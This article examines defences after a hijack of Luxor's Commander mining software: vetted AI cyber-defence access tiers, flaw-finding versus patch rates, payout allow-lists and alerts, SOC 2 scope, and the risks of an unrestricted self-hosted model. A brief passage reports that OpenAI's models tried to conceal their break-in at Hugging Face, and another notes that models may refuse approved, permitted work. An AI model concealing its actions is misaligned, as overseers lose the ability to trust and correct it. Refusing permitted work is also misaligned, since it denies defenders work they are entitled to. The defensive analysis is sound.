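Much defensive work needs no special access. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, any customer can use the company's ordinary models to look for flaws in their own source code. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes that let vetted defenders do work the ordinary models block. Some tiers cover red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

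| Access | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Confirming flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations with a qualified red team | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The riskiest authorised tests |
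| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Authorised test attacks, including with specialised models |

Defense Access would suit a company like Luxor. By early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a two-day target for decisions, down from seven business days in October. Approval covers work on a company's own products, so Luxor could examine Commander, but it would need separate approval to test a customer's mining site as a service. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but has fallen behind because of high demand. An in-house team applying for it has to document its experience and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

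Anthropic warns that its models may still refuse permitted work after approval. OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol for Daybreak Blue users, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red access. A company with Blue access may therefore have to choose between a better model and one that refuses less often.

Some companies will not get access at all. Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A mining service in a country whose laws count against its application might have no alternative to an open-weight model.

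Luxor would probably not have qualified for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for the most widely used software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme added about 150 organisations in June, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Luxor has only thousands of customers.

But a company no longer needs to join Glasswing to benefit from a model of this class. In August, Anthropic began letting customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with the successor model (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The service returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers cannot give the model other instructions, which makes it much harder to misuse. The scans were available almost three months before the hijack, at the model's normal price.

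Luxor has not said whether it tried any of these services. If it did and found them too restrictive, an open-weight model would be a sensible addition for the tasks that commercial models refuse. For most companies, though, it makes sense to start with a commercial scan, which they can begin without buying hardware.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Both options produce a list of possible flaws that somebody has to check. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security specialists, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 findings the model had rated serious. About 91% of the findings were real flaws, but only 62% were serious.

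Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, the projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that some projects fix flaws without announcing it. It also admitted that maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

By September, Anthropic still listed few of the findings as fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in total, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, or 1.6% of the total, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

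The 1.6% figure is a poor guide to what Luxor could achieve, because Anthropic had not yet told the projects about most of the findings. Companies also repair their own code faster than volunteers do. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning service, customers used an earlier model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Luxor owns Commander's code and can change it without persuading anyone else.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, though the note gives no measurements to support this. If he is right, Hansen's plan looks better, since a company would lose little by using an open-weight model.

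A company also needs people who can act on the findings. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that a rural water authority that gets a better scanner through OpenAI's offer of subsidised access still has the same two engineers. Luxor is a small company too, and pausing feature work may improve its security more than the GPUs do, because it frees engineers to make repairs.

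These results are all counts of flaws found and fixed. Such counts are useful, but they don't show that companies using AI suffer fewer break-ins, because a company can fix 99 flaws and still lose control of its customers' machines through a single remaining one.

### Safeguards that work without AI

Anthropic recommends conventional defences alongside AI. Its advice includes controls from the US standards agency NIST and the UK's NCSC, such as secure default settings, thorough logs and multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. These help even when a patch arrives late. Anthropic also requires multi-factor authentication before it grants Defense Access, and OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key. The NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

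Mining companies can add their own safeguards against an unauthorised pool change. It is not publicly known which of the following safeguards Luxor or the affected customers had in place on 14 November, so this list is not evidence that anyone was careless.

The most direct defense against the theft is a list of permitted payout accounts. Before a machine accepts new pool settings, a program at the site checks that the account or Bitcoin address belongs to the owner. If it does not, the program rejects the change and the machine keeps mining for its owner. The list has to be stored where the dashboard cannot edit it, or an intruder could add another address.

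A cruder version is a firewall rule that lets machines connect only to the owner's usual pools. Anthropic asks organisations with Red Team Access to set comparable limits on outgoing connections. The rule would not stop a thief who has an account at one of the permitted pools. If it blocks the pool the thief has chosen, a machine without a working backup pool has nowhere to send its work. The thief earns nothing, but the owner still loses income until somebody restores the settings.

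Requiring a second person to approve bulk changes would stop a thief who has only one employee's password. Sites rarely change pools, so a short delay would do little harm, and one person could still approve routine commands such as reboots. But an approval step inside the dashboard may fail if the dashboard has a flaw. Luxor says it patched a fault, so its customers' approval rules might not have helped in November.

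Companies can limit how many passwords are worth stealing by separating permission to view an account from permission to change it. An accountant, for example, can check a site's income without being able to change its pool. A thief who steals a view-only login may get confidential data but cannot redirect the company's hashrate.

Alerts can shorten a diversion, though they do not prevent one. According to Hashrate Index, Commander can send an alert when a machine's hashrate falls below a chosen level. This detects broken machines but not diverted ones, so the owner also needs an alert for a drop in the shares reaching the usual pool.

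Random variation would hardly interfere with such an alert at a large site. If each of 5,000 machines sends six shares a minute, the pool expects 300,000 shares in ten minutes, give or take about 550 (the square root of 300,000), or 0.2%. A fall of 5% could not be chance, but the site might have reduced its power because electricity had become expensive. Comparing the pool's figure with the hashrate the machines report would distinguish this from a hijack. If the machines report 1 EH/s and the pool receives work worth only 0.5 EH/s, the rest is probably going somewhere else. The alert should reach staff without passing through the fleet-management software, so that an intruder there cannot turn it off.

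Finally, a site needs a way to control its machines when it cannot trust the dashboard. Commander's agent needs only outgoing connections to Luxor's cloud, so the site does not have to accept incoming ones, but this does not protect it from someone who controls Luxor's side. The site should keep a copy of its correct pool settings and a program on the local network that can write them to every machine. Staff could then disconnect the agent and repair thousands of machines in one operation instead of visiting each machine's settings page.

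### An alert after ten minutes or twelve hours

Consider a customer with 1 EH/s. At the mid-November difficulty and price, it earned roughly 0.02 bitcoin an hour (more exactly 0.0194), or $1,250. If a thief diverts all of its machines, then

loss = 0.0194 bitcoin × (hours until the alert + hours until the machines are back).

| Time of alert | Loss before the alert | Total loss if repairs take two more hours |
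|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | 0.003 bitcoin ($210) | 0.042 bitcoin ($2,700) |
| After 12 hours | 0.23 bitcoin ($15,000) | 0.27 bitcoin ($17,400) |

Twelve hours is a realistic delay if a diversion begins on Saturday evening and nobody looks at the pool account until Sunday morning. By the time of the alert, the customer has lost 72 times as much as it would have with a ten-minute alert. Once the table includes two hours of repairs, the loss is about six and a half times as large. A fast alert is much more valuable to a site that can also restore its machines quickly.

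If the November diversion lasted about 2.6 hours, as the payments from OCEAN suggest, this customer would have lost about $3,200. An alert ten minutes after the diversion began, followed by an immediate repair, would have saved about $3,000 of that. This would have worked equally well against an AI agent, a thief with a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

### What Luxor's SOC 2 audit covers

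Customers cannot inspect the safeguards inside a vendor's cloud, so they often rely on outside audits. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent auditor reviews a company's controls, such as how it grants staff access to systems and approves software changes. A Type 2 examination also tests whether the controls worked over a period.

The auditor A-LIGN completed Luxor's latest SOC 2 examination on 5 January 2026. According to Luxor, the examination covered the security and availability of its mining pool and firmware. Luxor did not mention Commander, which came later, or processing integrity, an optional part of SOC 2 that covers whether a system's operations are complete, accurate and authorised. That part would be especially relevant to software that changes who gets paid. Luxor's other audit, SOC 1, concerns controls that affect its clients' financial reporting.

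The SOC 2 report is still useful to a Commander customer, since the product may share staff, login systems and procedures with the pool. But auditors do not search every line of code, so a company can pass with a serious flaw in its software, and the hijack does not show that A-LIGN did its job badly. Luxor has SOC 2 examinations every year, and the next could include Commander. Customers can check whether it does in the report's description of the system, because a SOC 2 badge on a website does not show which products the auditor examined.

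The audit might also help Luxor get better commercial models. Anthropic accepts a current SOC 2 Type 2 report as evidence of a company's security programme when its in-house red team applies for Red Team Access, though the team must also meet the other conditions.

### The risks of an unrestricted model

A model that refuses nothing will also help an intruder or a dishonest employee. Luxor's models need Commander's source code to search it for flaws, and their results will include unfixed ones. An attacker who broke into the server running the models would find the code, the list of flaws and a model that would help exploit them. Anthropic argues that direct access to a powerful model carries the most risk, and that users who receive only a patch or an alert can do much less harm. Anthropic sells that kind of restricted service, but its reasoning is sound even so.

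Commercial providers also monitor how customers use their models. A company that runs a model on its own GPUs has nobody outside doing this, so it has to keep its own records of use and have someone other than the model's main users review them.

An agent can also go beyond its task without anyone intending harm. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's models tried to conceal their break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI has far more experience controlling such models than a mining company does. A company that follows Hansen's advice should run its tests on an isolated copy of its software, with no connection to customers' machines and no working passwords. It should also have a person review each fix before release, as Anthropic requires for its scanning service. Luxor has not said publicly how it isolates its models.

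### The "good guy with a gun"

Hansen compared the remedy to a "good guy with a gun". The phrase comes from the American gun control debate, in which Wayne LaPierre of the National Rifle Association argued in 2012 that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. The comparison fits in one respect, because attackers and defenders can use the same models, and taking the models away from defenders would not stop attackers from using them.

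The comparison with guns fails because a person with a gun stops an attacker by shooting or threatening to shoot, while Luxor's models help by finding flaws in its own software, ideally months before an attack. Once Luxor has fixed a flaw, nobody can use it, with or without AI. A company defending its software also has advantages that someone in a gunfight lacks, including the source code, permission to test everything, and the power to decide what a stolen account can do.

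The slogan also implies that every company needs its own AI, which is poor advice for most of Luxor's customers. A mining company has no access to Commander's source code, so buying GPUs to run an AI would not enable it to repair the product. It would do better to spend an afternoon setting up an alert at its pool and a list of permitted payout accounts.
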